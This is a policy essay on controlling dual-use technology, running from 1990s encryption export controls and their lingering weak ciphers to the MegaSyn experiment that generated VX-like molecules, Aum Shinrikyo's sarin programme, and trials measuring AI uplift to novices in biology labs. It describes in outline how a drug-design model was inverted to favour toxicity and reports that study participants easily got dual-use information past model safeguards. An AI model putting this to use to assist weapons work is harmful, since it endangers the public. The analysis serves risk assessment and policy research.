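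Some of the rules were hard to defend. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had encryption source code printed in the back. The department allowed the book but restricted a disk containing the same code. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his own encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States* he argued that source code is speech, and that requiring an author to get a licence before publishing it violates the First Amendment. A district court agreed, as did a panel of appeal judges in May 1999. The appeal court then withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

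The National Research Council's 1996 report recommended relaxing the export controls on encryption without abolishing them. The committee, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances, concluded that widespread use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run" and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. It advised making products with 56-bit keys easy to export, but it still wanted to keep some controls to "buy time" for the national security agencies to adjust. It also wanted those agencies and the police to develop new technical capabilities before encryption became ubiquitous, and it expected these to help more than key escrow would.

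The government relaxed its controls gradually. In November 1996 it took commercial encryption off the munitions list but made key escrow a condition for exporting stronger products. It dropped that condition for 56-bit products in September 1998. A year later it announced the end of nearly all restrictions on retail products. A January 2000 rule let companies export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government buyers. Restrictions on sales to sanctioned countries and foreign governments remained.

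Foreign competition and pressure from industry were two reasons for the retreat. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, in nearly 70 countries. The Economic Strategy Institute had forecast in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The range is so wide that the forecast is mostly useful as a sign of how strongly business opposed the controls. By then a majority of the House of Representatives was sponsoring a bill to relax them.

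### What the controls delayed

The Economic Strategy Institute asserted that the controls had no discernible effect on national security. The National Research Council's committee, whose cleared members could see classified evidence, disagreed and found that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no such foreign software.

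Critics pointed to a survey by Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Many of these were separate programs that people had to find, install and remember to use. Some were also poor, such as a British product that accepted a key of a single character. The controls did little to stop motivated users, who could get good encryption from the internet, or the major powers, which wrote their own. They mainly affected people who would use encryption if it came with their software but would not go looking for it.

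It is harder to tell how much of the delay the rules caused. As the committee acknowledged, few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them. Later history suggests that indifference and inconvenience mattered a lot. In 2015, fifteen years after the controls ended, only 30–45% of the pages people opened in Chrome came over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, according to Google. The figure reached 95–99% around 2020. The controls may have contributed to this slow start, since engineers laid the foundations of the web during the dispute, and Blaze thinks it distracted them from security.

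Police lost access later still. American courts authorized 3,194 wiretaps in 2010. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never prevented them from recovering the evidence. In 2015 they encountered it in seven state and six federal cases, according to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* records 1,735 authorized wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 of them and failed to decrypt 486 of those. The true effect is probably larger, because officers who expect encrypted messages have little reason to ask for a wiretap.

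Police used some of the intervening years to adapt. Blaze explains that investigators learned to collect messages from the sender's or recipient's computer, where they are usually readable, roughly as the committee had recommended. However, wiretap statistics exclude foreign intelligence gathering, which the export controls chiefly protected. Whatever the NSA gained from the delay is still mostly secret, so the policy's main benefit can't be weighed against its drawbacks.

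### Weak ciphers that outlasted the controls

The export rules continued to weaken security long after they ended. To comply, engineers had written deliberately weak "export" ciphers into the standards that browsers and websites use to set up a secure connection. The ciphers remained in the standards after 2000, and many operators left them switched on so that old software would still work. By 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit export key for about $100.

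On 3 March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a weakness that let an attacker force some modern browsers to use export-grade encryption. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the public internet and found that 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the weak ciphers, as did 26.3% of all HTTPS servers and 9.6% of the million most popular domains. A week later, the share among servers with trusted certificates had fallen to 6.5%, but the US Senate's website was still listed as vulnerable.

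In May, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) disclosed the Logjam attack, which exploited a different set of export ciphers. It affected 8.4% of the top million domains, 3.4% of trusted websites and 14.8% of mail servers that offered encryption. Another attack, DROWN, put a third of all HTTPS servers at risk in March 2016, 16 years after export-grade encryption became obsolete.

These figures measure exposure. Nobody has counted the victims, if there were any. FREAK also depended on browser bugs, and operators could have switched off the old ciphers years earlier. But Adrian (2016) argues in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the regulations before engineers designed the protocol. That seems right. The policy made eavesdropping easier for intelligence agencies for perhaps a decade, but it left a fault in shared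 infrastructure that anyone could exploit for much longer.

### Comparison with AI that finds flaws or designs molecules

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. It can hide a crime from investigators, but it cannot break into a hospital's computers or poison anyone. Kehl and colleagues cite the growth of online banking and shopping as proof that the opponents of control were right, and on encryption they have a strong case. But that growth is much weaker evidence against controlling a technology that can do the damage itself.

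Software that finds security flaws resembles PGP in that nobody can recall it once its weights are published, and restrictions on it can affect defenders as well as attackers. Alan Davidson, a lawyer for a civil liberties group, told Congress that criminals and rogue governments already had the strongest encryption while law-abiding people lacked it in the mass-market products they used. Hugging Face had a similar complaint in 2026, when hosted models refused to help it analyse an attack.

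In one respect, a flaw-finding model is harder to control than encryption was. Eavesdroppers benefited as long as most people didn't bother to encrypt, so even slight inconvenience helped them. But a few determined attackers can cause serious harm with a flaw-finding model, and inconvenience is less likely to stop them.

Other differences strengthen the case for control. One programmer could write PGP from published mathematics, whereas the strongest AI models need expensive hardware and come from a few companies, which can keep the weights on their own servers. A copy of PGP also kept protecting its owner's messages for years, but a model that finds security flaws becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find. Delaying its release can therefore reduce the eventual harm, if defenders fix those flaws in the meantime.

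Unlike the export ciphers, such a model would not leave a hidden weakness in everyone else's software if it were kept private. A more relevant lesson is Adrian's conclusion that engineers cannot give people different encryption according to their citizenship, because internet traffic constantly crosses borders. The American government ran into a similar difficulty in 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from a hosted AI model.

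The precedent is weakest for software that designs molecules. Such a program can spread just as PGP did, but someone still has to make the molecule it designs, while PGP produced an encrypted message that was ready to send.

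## The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents

In 2020 the organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on new science and its use in weapons, asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The North Carolina company looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, and its scientists had never considered the question. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to answer it by misusing their own software. With Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, they published the result in 2022 as *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence.

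### Reversing the score for toxicity

Software of this kind has two main parts. A *generative model*, trained on known molecules to capture how atoms fit together, produces thousands of new molecules. *Predictors*, trained on laboratory measurements, estimate what each molecule would do in the body. The software combines these estimates into a score, which goes up if the molecule seems likely to act on the protein that matters in a disease and down if it seems likely to be toxic. The generative model then produces more molecules like the high scorers, and the cycle repeats. This gives chemists a shortlist of molecules that may be worth making and testing.

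For the conference, the team reversed one function of the company's program, MegaSyn, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They asked for substances similar to the nerve agent VX but did not enter its structure. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team needed only a bit of programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac. In less than six hours the program produced about 40,000 molecules, including VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than VX.

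Urbina found it surreal that the run so closely resembled ordinary work. The company had already used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same molecular target as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. A filter that blocked every molecule acting on that target would have blocked the Alzheimer's research too.

The company owned MegaSyn and could decide who used it. But the data were public, the computer was old, and other groups had similar generative models. Keeping MegaSyn private would hardly have stopped a competent programmer from producing such a list, so the futility argument looks right on this narrow point. It is much less clear how useful the list would have been to an attacker.

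### The value of 40,000 candidates

Nobody made any of the molecules. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and decided not to narrow down the results, even on a computer.

The predictions were also least reliable for the molecules predicted to be most toxic. A predictor is trained on substances whose toxicity has already been measured, and very few of those are as toxic as VX, so a molecule with a still higher score lies at or beyond the edge of the data. Sorting thousands of molecules by score also puts the predictor's overestimates at the top, along with the molecules that are truly toxic. The reappearance of VX suggests that the scores had some meaning. But an attacker with the list could not tell which of the new molecules were as toxic as predicted without making and testing them, which would be a research programme in itself.

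Attackers hardly need new agents. Replying to the commentary in *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) dismissed the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". Sarin, the nerve agent that terrorists have used to greatest effect, dates from the 1930s. A better design tool raises only the chance of completing the first step from idea to harm, which is settling on a workable agent. If an attacker already has a 95% chance of completing that step, a perfect tool raises the overall chance of success by about a twentieth.

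A new molecule does have the advantage of appearing on no control list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. In practice, inspectors and exporters concentrate on its *schedules*, which list known agents and some of their *precursors*, the ingredients used to make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance, set up a working group on AI in 2025. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), estimates that thousands of possible relatives of the known agents may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. This gap probably matters most for government laboratories, which have the staff to make and test new substances, and least for a terrorist group that could use a known one.

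Outside experts who spoke to Scientific American disagreed about how worrying this was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the software would readily help to develop a weapon. Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative science at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. That would be true for a programme that is waiting for a design, but any other programme is delayed by the later steps.

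### Aum Shinrikyo and the later steps

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a yoga school and later preached that Armageddon was coming, attempted all of those steps in the early 1990s. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) reconstructed its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The team, led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, interviewed former cult leaders, some of them in a Tokyo prison.

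Few terrorist groups have had Aum Shinrikyo's resources. An earlier article also titled *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) reports that one of the cult's leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion in March 1995. The cult had 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide, ran restaurants and a computer business, and recruited scientists and engineers, most of them young and inexperienced.

**Synthesis skill.** The cult Aum Supreme Truth took less than a year to make a small amount of nerve agent. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, took charge of its chemical research in March 1993 and had produced sarin by the end of that year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Aum Supreme Truth (AUM)*. The cult had started on biological weapons earlier, with a laboratory in place by 1990, but its several attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in Tokyo caused no reported injuries.

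Danzig explained the contrast when he presented the study. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow the recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's leading biologist was a virologist with little experience of bacteria, and other microbes contaminated his cultures. If Danzig is right, tacit knowledge is a lower barrier in small-scale chemistry than in biology, and written instructions are more useful. The OPCW group does count tacit knowledge among the historical obstacles to chemical weapons, but its examples are troubleshooting, optimisation and scaling up, which are closer to the problems the cult's chemists had.

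Aum Shinrikyo had little trouble getting the ingredients for poison gas, because it could buy equipment and materials on the open market and the Chemical Weapons Convention had not yet taken effect. Japan also had no law that specifically banned making poison gas. Police had evidence that the cult was making it but could not prosecute, according to a newspaper column that Wittes (2011) quotes in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*.

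Today almost every country belongs to the convention. Members must make chemical weapons a crime, declare factories that handle scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, and let inspectors visit them. Many governments also require licences to export precursors. The cult's purchases therefore show what a rich group could do without precursor controls, but not how well the present controls work. Precursors are harder to control than enriched uranium because many have ordinary industrial uses and companies trade them in large quantities. Governments couldn't keep them scarce, though suppliers can refuse strange orders.

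The cult wanted far more sarin than a laboratory could make, so it built a factory, Satyan 7, near Mount Fuji and disguised it as a shrine. The factory was meant to produce thousands of kilograms a year, which Olson calls nearly battlefield quantities. Its equipment was first-rate, but its design was crude by industrial standards. The cult shut it down after an accident in the summer of 1994. That autumn it tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to restart production. The factory was still out of service when the cult attacked Tokyo.

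**Stability and delivery.** The agent also has to stay potent and reach people in a sufficient dose. According to Fox News's report on the study, the cult never found a way to spread any of its agents precisely. In June 1994, members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto to kill three judges about to rule on a property dispute. The wind shifted, and the judges survived, but people in a nearby apartment building died. On 20 March 1995, members left packages of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush, with no device for dispersing it.

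The Matsumoto attack killed 8 people and injured about 660. In Tokyo, 13 people died and 6,226 told the police they had been injured, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. The reported injuries varied widely in severity. Olson had earlier counted just under 3,800 injured in Tokyo, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment, some for only a few hours.

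Most of these obstacles came from the difficulty of the work, but one, police action, was deliberate. The study called the police pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax". Even so, occasional police action, or just the expectation of it, badly disrupted the weapons work, and the cult shelved its programmes several times. This is better evidence for control than the accident at Satyan 7, because a government caused the disruption and could have acted much more vigorously. But pressure could also provoke the cult, which carried out the subway attack to try to forestall raids it had learned the police were planning.

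Someone who thinks the later steps protect us well can point to how little the cult achieved. It had money, chemists, a factory and about five years, and it hoped to bring down the Japanese state, but it killed 21 people with sarin. A month after the Tokyo attack, two men with far fewer resources killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) similarly conclude from the cult's nuclear and chemical projects that even a wealthy violent group faces numerous obstacles.

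The same history also gives cause for concern, because the cult did make a nerve agent and kill people with it, despite bizarre beliefs and repeated accidents. According to the summary of the CNAS study that Wittes reproduces, the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested, and a terrorist group's failures should be treated as a warning that it may succeed if it persists. Nehorayoff and colleagues blame some of the cult's difficulties on fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership, all of which a more sober group might avoid. However, Danzig's team expected other terrorist organisations to have similar problems, because secrecy cuts them off from expertise and hierarchy puts the wrong people in charge.

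Both readings fit the facts, since one concerns how much harm occurs and the other whether any occurs. The later steps seem to have kept deaths far below what the cult intended, but they did not prevent an attack, and nobody should expect them to stop every group with a competent chemist. One case can't show how often such a group would get as far as this one or further.

MegaSyn would not have helped with any of the cult's main problems, because the cult already had a nerve agent. It lacked someone who could repair the plant's design and get it running safely. An AI model that could do the Russian engineers' work would be a much more serious concern than one that lists molecules.

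### Software and laboratories that bear on the later steps

Some newer tools go beyond the first step. *Retrosynthesis* software starts with the molecule a chemist wants, works backwards to simpler ingredients, and proposes a series of reactions to connect them. The OPCW group concluded that such tools can make a synthesis technically easier to plan and shorten the search for a workable route. Some vendors do little or nothing to vet their customers, and anyone can install the open-source versions on their own computer.

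The group warned that retrosynthesis software might undermine precursor controls by finding routes to known agents from ingredients that the schedules leave out. Governments can add chemicals to the schedules, but amending a treaty takes longer than running the software, and many possible ingredients are too common to restrict. The group recommended that the OPCW explore using the same software to look for these gaps before others do. A general ban on the tools would hinder that work.

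Someone still has to carry out a route found by computer, and *cloud laboratories* could change who that is. A customer sends instructions over the internet, and robots at the provider's site do the experiment, so the customer never handles the chemicals. Police or export officials who watch for suspicious purchases would then see only part of the activity. But the provider sees every order and can refuse it. The OPCW group cites a count by the research organisation RAND that found only 15 organisations running such laboratories. While there are so few, they could serve as a chokepoint if they check who their customers are and what they ask for. *Self-driving laboratories*, in which AI also chooses the next experiment, could take over more of the troubleshooting, though automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research.

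The commentary on MegaSyn had proposed controls earlier in the chain. It suggested that companies offer sensitive models through an interface on their own servers, provide the code and data on request, and vet users before granting access. It also called for a hotline to report suspicious work and for better ethical training, especially for computing students. Ekins added that the interface could limit how many molecules a user generates and steer the results away from toxic ones. Such limits work only on hosted models, and by 2026 people could run several programs at home.

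Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that governments should tax AI products according to the risk they pose, because nobody can monitor a language model that runs on local hardware. They are right about conversations with the model, but buying chemicals or building a plant leaves traces whatever software the buyer used. Pan and Cheng also point out that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires every state to have and enforce laws against terrorists acquiring chemical weapons.

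The OPCW has moved slowly, and four years after the MegaSyn commentary, most of the defensive work had been recommended but not done. Its scientific advisers noted the growing databases of biologically active chemicals in 2012 and urged it to keep assessing AI in 2018. It held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, three months after the commentary came out, and a conference in Morocco with 190 participants in October 2024. The 15-member working group met during 2025 and published 16 recommendations in March 2026. They include keeping a list of companies that sell synthesis software, drawing up signs of misuse that national authorities can look for, building ties with AI developers, chemists and journals, and hiring data scientists and software engineers. The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so its influence on software companies depends on persuasion.

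According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, AI developers, in reports on their models, and the British and American government institutes that assess AI risks all treat a major AI-assisted chemical attack as a credible concern. That doesn't establish how much the models help. When OpenAI examined GPT-4 in 2023, it identified the main danger as the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information, which saves a user research time. Later models can do far more than GPT-4, but saving research time is still different from getting a chemical plant to work.

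The important measure is *uplift*, how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they already had. The OPCW group's chapter on synthesis and automation draws on reviews of what the tools can do and reports no measurement of uplift in chemistry. A trial could measure it by giving some participants an AI model and others only the internet, and asking both groups to make a harmless substance. To be relevant to a case like Aum Shinrikyo's, the trial would also have to test whether participants can scale up the process and recover when something goes wrong.

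## Trials of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology

In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site ran a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half of them could consult the best AI models then available. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant difference between the two halves in how many people completed the main tasks. Some of the same models were already outscoring professional virologists on written tests.

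### Written tests and planning exercises

Researchers started with studies that cost less than laboratory trials. In 2024 RAND and OpenAI each asked people to plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Neither found a significant difference, although model refusals hindered RAND's participants and OpenAI was testing GPT-4. That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that public models did not meaningfully add to the risk already posed by the internet. These findings are now mostly of historical interest because the models improved so quickly.

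In April 2025 Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Respondents must pick out every correct statement from a list for each question. Virologists who could search the internet averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models and helped with the Active Site trial, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. The UK AI Security Institute also judged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that models had overtaken researchers with PhDs at laboratory troubleshooting.

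A model's score doesn't show whether a novice could get the same answers from it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this on eight sets of written and programming tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

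The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time, which makes the comparison between them less impressive. The study was also small, with ten people from fields such as English and philosophy doing the six written tests, alternating between working with and without models. Even so, the lower end of the interval is well above a doubling.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using all the help available. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, which suggests refusals were a weak control in 2025.

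Anthropic ran a planning trial in the same year. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some of them could use Claude with its safeguards removed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Active Site's laboratory trial used the same model.

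### How the laboratory trial worked

The trial concerned *reverse genetics*, the building of a virus from its known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues replaced this with five separate tasks that used harmless materials and would not produce anything dangerous even if combined. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers committed in advance to judging the trial by its primary outcome, which was completing all three of the middle tasks.

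Most participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. The developers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

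Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. The instructions gave the goal of each task but no method, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff gave no technical help, and firewalls blocked email and chat. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

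The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did not have to raise money, obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial did not test how much those obstacles would hinder an attacker. The DNA task was simpler than it would be in a real project, and nobody had to join the steps together. In other ways the trial was harder, because an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home (which the rules forbade) and recruit people who already had the skills.

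### What the trial found and what it could have missed

Four people with AI models and five people without them completed all three core tasks. The table shows the success rate for each task. A ratio above 1 favours the group with models.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
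| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a difference that is significant on its own. But the researchers compared several tasks and did not correct for this, so one was more likely to look significant by chance.

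Results on partial progress point the same way. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI models was ahead at 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks, using a statistical model they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is probably the fairest summary of the trial. The AI models of mid-2025 seem to have helped novices a little, and are very unlikely to have made them five times as successful.

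The trial could easily have missed an effect between those two. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

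Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks without a teacher, five of them using only the internet. The difficulty of the work stopped most of the novices. No rule or supplier blocked them, so the trial is not evidence that a control succeeded.

The danger added by a given uplift is also hard to estimate. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who are already skilled, or if many novices would fail at later steps.

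### Why test scores and finished experiments diverge

Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold improvement on tasks that involved no laboratory work, while the laboratory trial suggested an improvement of about 1.4-fold. The two studies used many of the same models, so differences in AI quality can't explain much of the gap. The participants and measures also differed, but the difference in tasks was probably the main reason.

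An expert who writes a test question has already done much of the work by noticing that something is wrong, deciding which details matter and describing them in technical terms. A novice whose cells are dying may not notice until the next day, and may then ask about the wrong thing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, therefore describes the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report covers only the text-only questions and omits the 172 of 279 that need images, although much laboratory troubleshooting starts with looking at something.

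Novices also have trouble recognising a bad answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used the models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right materials at about the same rate. An expert might have caught the mistakes, which could be why AI has sped up the work of trained researchers in other studies.

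The chances of success at each step of a procedure also multiply together, as they do along the chain from idea to harm. A novice with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 steps has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of finishing. Participants could repeat failed steps, so their actual chances were higher than this calculation suggests. Still, they could get credit for each correct answer on a written test, but would usually get none for an experiment until they finished it.

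Some of what the novices needed to learn was easier to pick up by watching than by reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group's opinion of the models fell, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

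There is little other laboratory evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos staff with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, with or without an AI model. The pilot had only about ten participants, so it could show that such a trial was feasible but not much about the size of any effect.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge in biology

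Whether better models will close the gap depends on what it consists of. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had doubted that the MegaSyn result meant much in practice, thinks it is largely tacit knowledge and organisation. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) she draws on the Soviet programme and several others. For instance, written procedures from an older site were not enough to get a new Soviet anthrax plant working, which also took years of work and specialists who had done it before. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks skill matters even more in biology, where living material behaves unpredictably and the ingredients are easier to get.

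She also argues that scientists learn from colleagues, and that a programme loses much of this learning if it divides them into secret compartments or puts the wrong people in charge. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, summarises her view that AI continues the same problem, because new tools create difficulties that require new expertise. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* adds that delicate laboratory procedures rely on muscle memory and the senses, which people develop through hands-on mentoring.

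Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue the opposite in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They think safety assessments wrongly assume that building a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They cite people who did demanding technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. They also cite published accounts of how scientists have constructed viruses, which they take as proof that the task can be explained in words. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

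Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Making explosives is chemistry, where written instructions may help more than they do in biology, as Aum Shinrikyo's production of sarin and failure with anthrax suggest. Brent and McKelvey judged the instructions without watching a novice try to follow them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases predate AI advisers that can answer questions at any hour. Many of them also concern production on a military scale, and someone working with a contagious agent might need a far smaller quantity.

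The Active Site trial offers some support to each side. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had not expected. The task was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. This result supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that people overstate the barrier, though videos probably helped more than language models did. Both groups did badly on the DNA task, where the models' known mistakes were about sequences and materials. That information can be written down, so tacit knowledge does not explain the errors. The errors also do not fit the claim that the models of the time could already supply what a novice needed.

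A better trial could distinguish between the two views by adding a third group of novices with a human mentor at the bench. If the mentored novices did much better than those with AI, the mentors would be supplying something the models could not. If the two groups did about equally well, Brent and McKelvey would have a strong case. If neither did much better than the internet group, the obstacle would be something else, such as a shortage of practice.

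It would also help to know why novices fail. If Brent and McKelvey are right, novices should fail mostly because their instructions are wrong or incomplete, and should fail less often as models improve. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, many people with correct instructions should still fail. Her claims about organisation need a different experiment, because the 153 people in the trial worked separately. Teams would have to spend many months on a harmless project and do everything from ordering supplies to testing the product.

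### Models released since the trial

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The newer evidence comes mostly from planning exercises and the developers' own judgements. In an exercise reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the graders did not consider even the best plan fully viable. The exercise involved trained people and no laboratory work, so unlike Active Site's trial, it did not test whether AI helps novices in the laboratory.

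Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model has reached *CB-1* if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has reached *CB-2* if it could do the work of the rare experts whose absence, in Anthropic's view, holds back the development of new weapons. A model that reaches either threshold needs stronger safeguards, so these judgements affect who can use it and for what.

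Anthropic has placed its recent models between the two thresholds, with varying confidence. It called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In July 2026 it treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September it judged, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* says the company treated that model as CB-1 later the same month. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* nonetheless warns that models of this class have enough biological knowledge to be misused to make dangerous weapons.

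A CB-1 judgement is compatible with the result of the laboratory trial. The models judged are a year newer than those in the trial, and a model can help meaningfully at one stage without getting many novices to the end. It is also reasonable for a developer to add safeguards before anyone has proved that they are necessary. However, the judgement is not a measurement of what people can do at the bench.

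In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on AI developers' safety documents, objected that Anthropic had narrowed the higher threshold from significantly helping attackers to replacing scarce human experts. This change makes the threshold harder to reach and assumes that expertise is the only bottleneck that matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it among its policy updates. Anthropic's reasoning is partly persuasive, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also regards expertise as the main obstacle. But a model could save an expert team months of work without replacing anyone on it, and the revised threshold would give that help little weight.

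Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability beforehand. One difficulty is that the most informative tests need skilled people and a lot of time. The developer also chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own product has passed, all shortly before a release in which it has a commercial interest.

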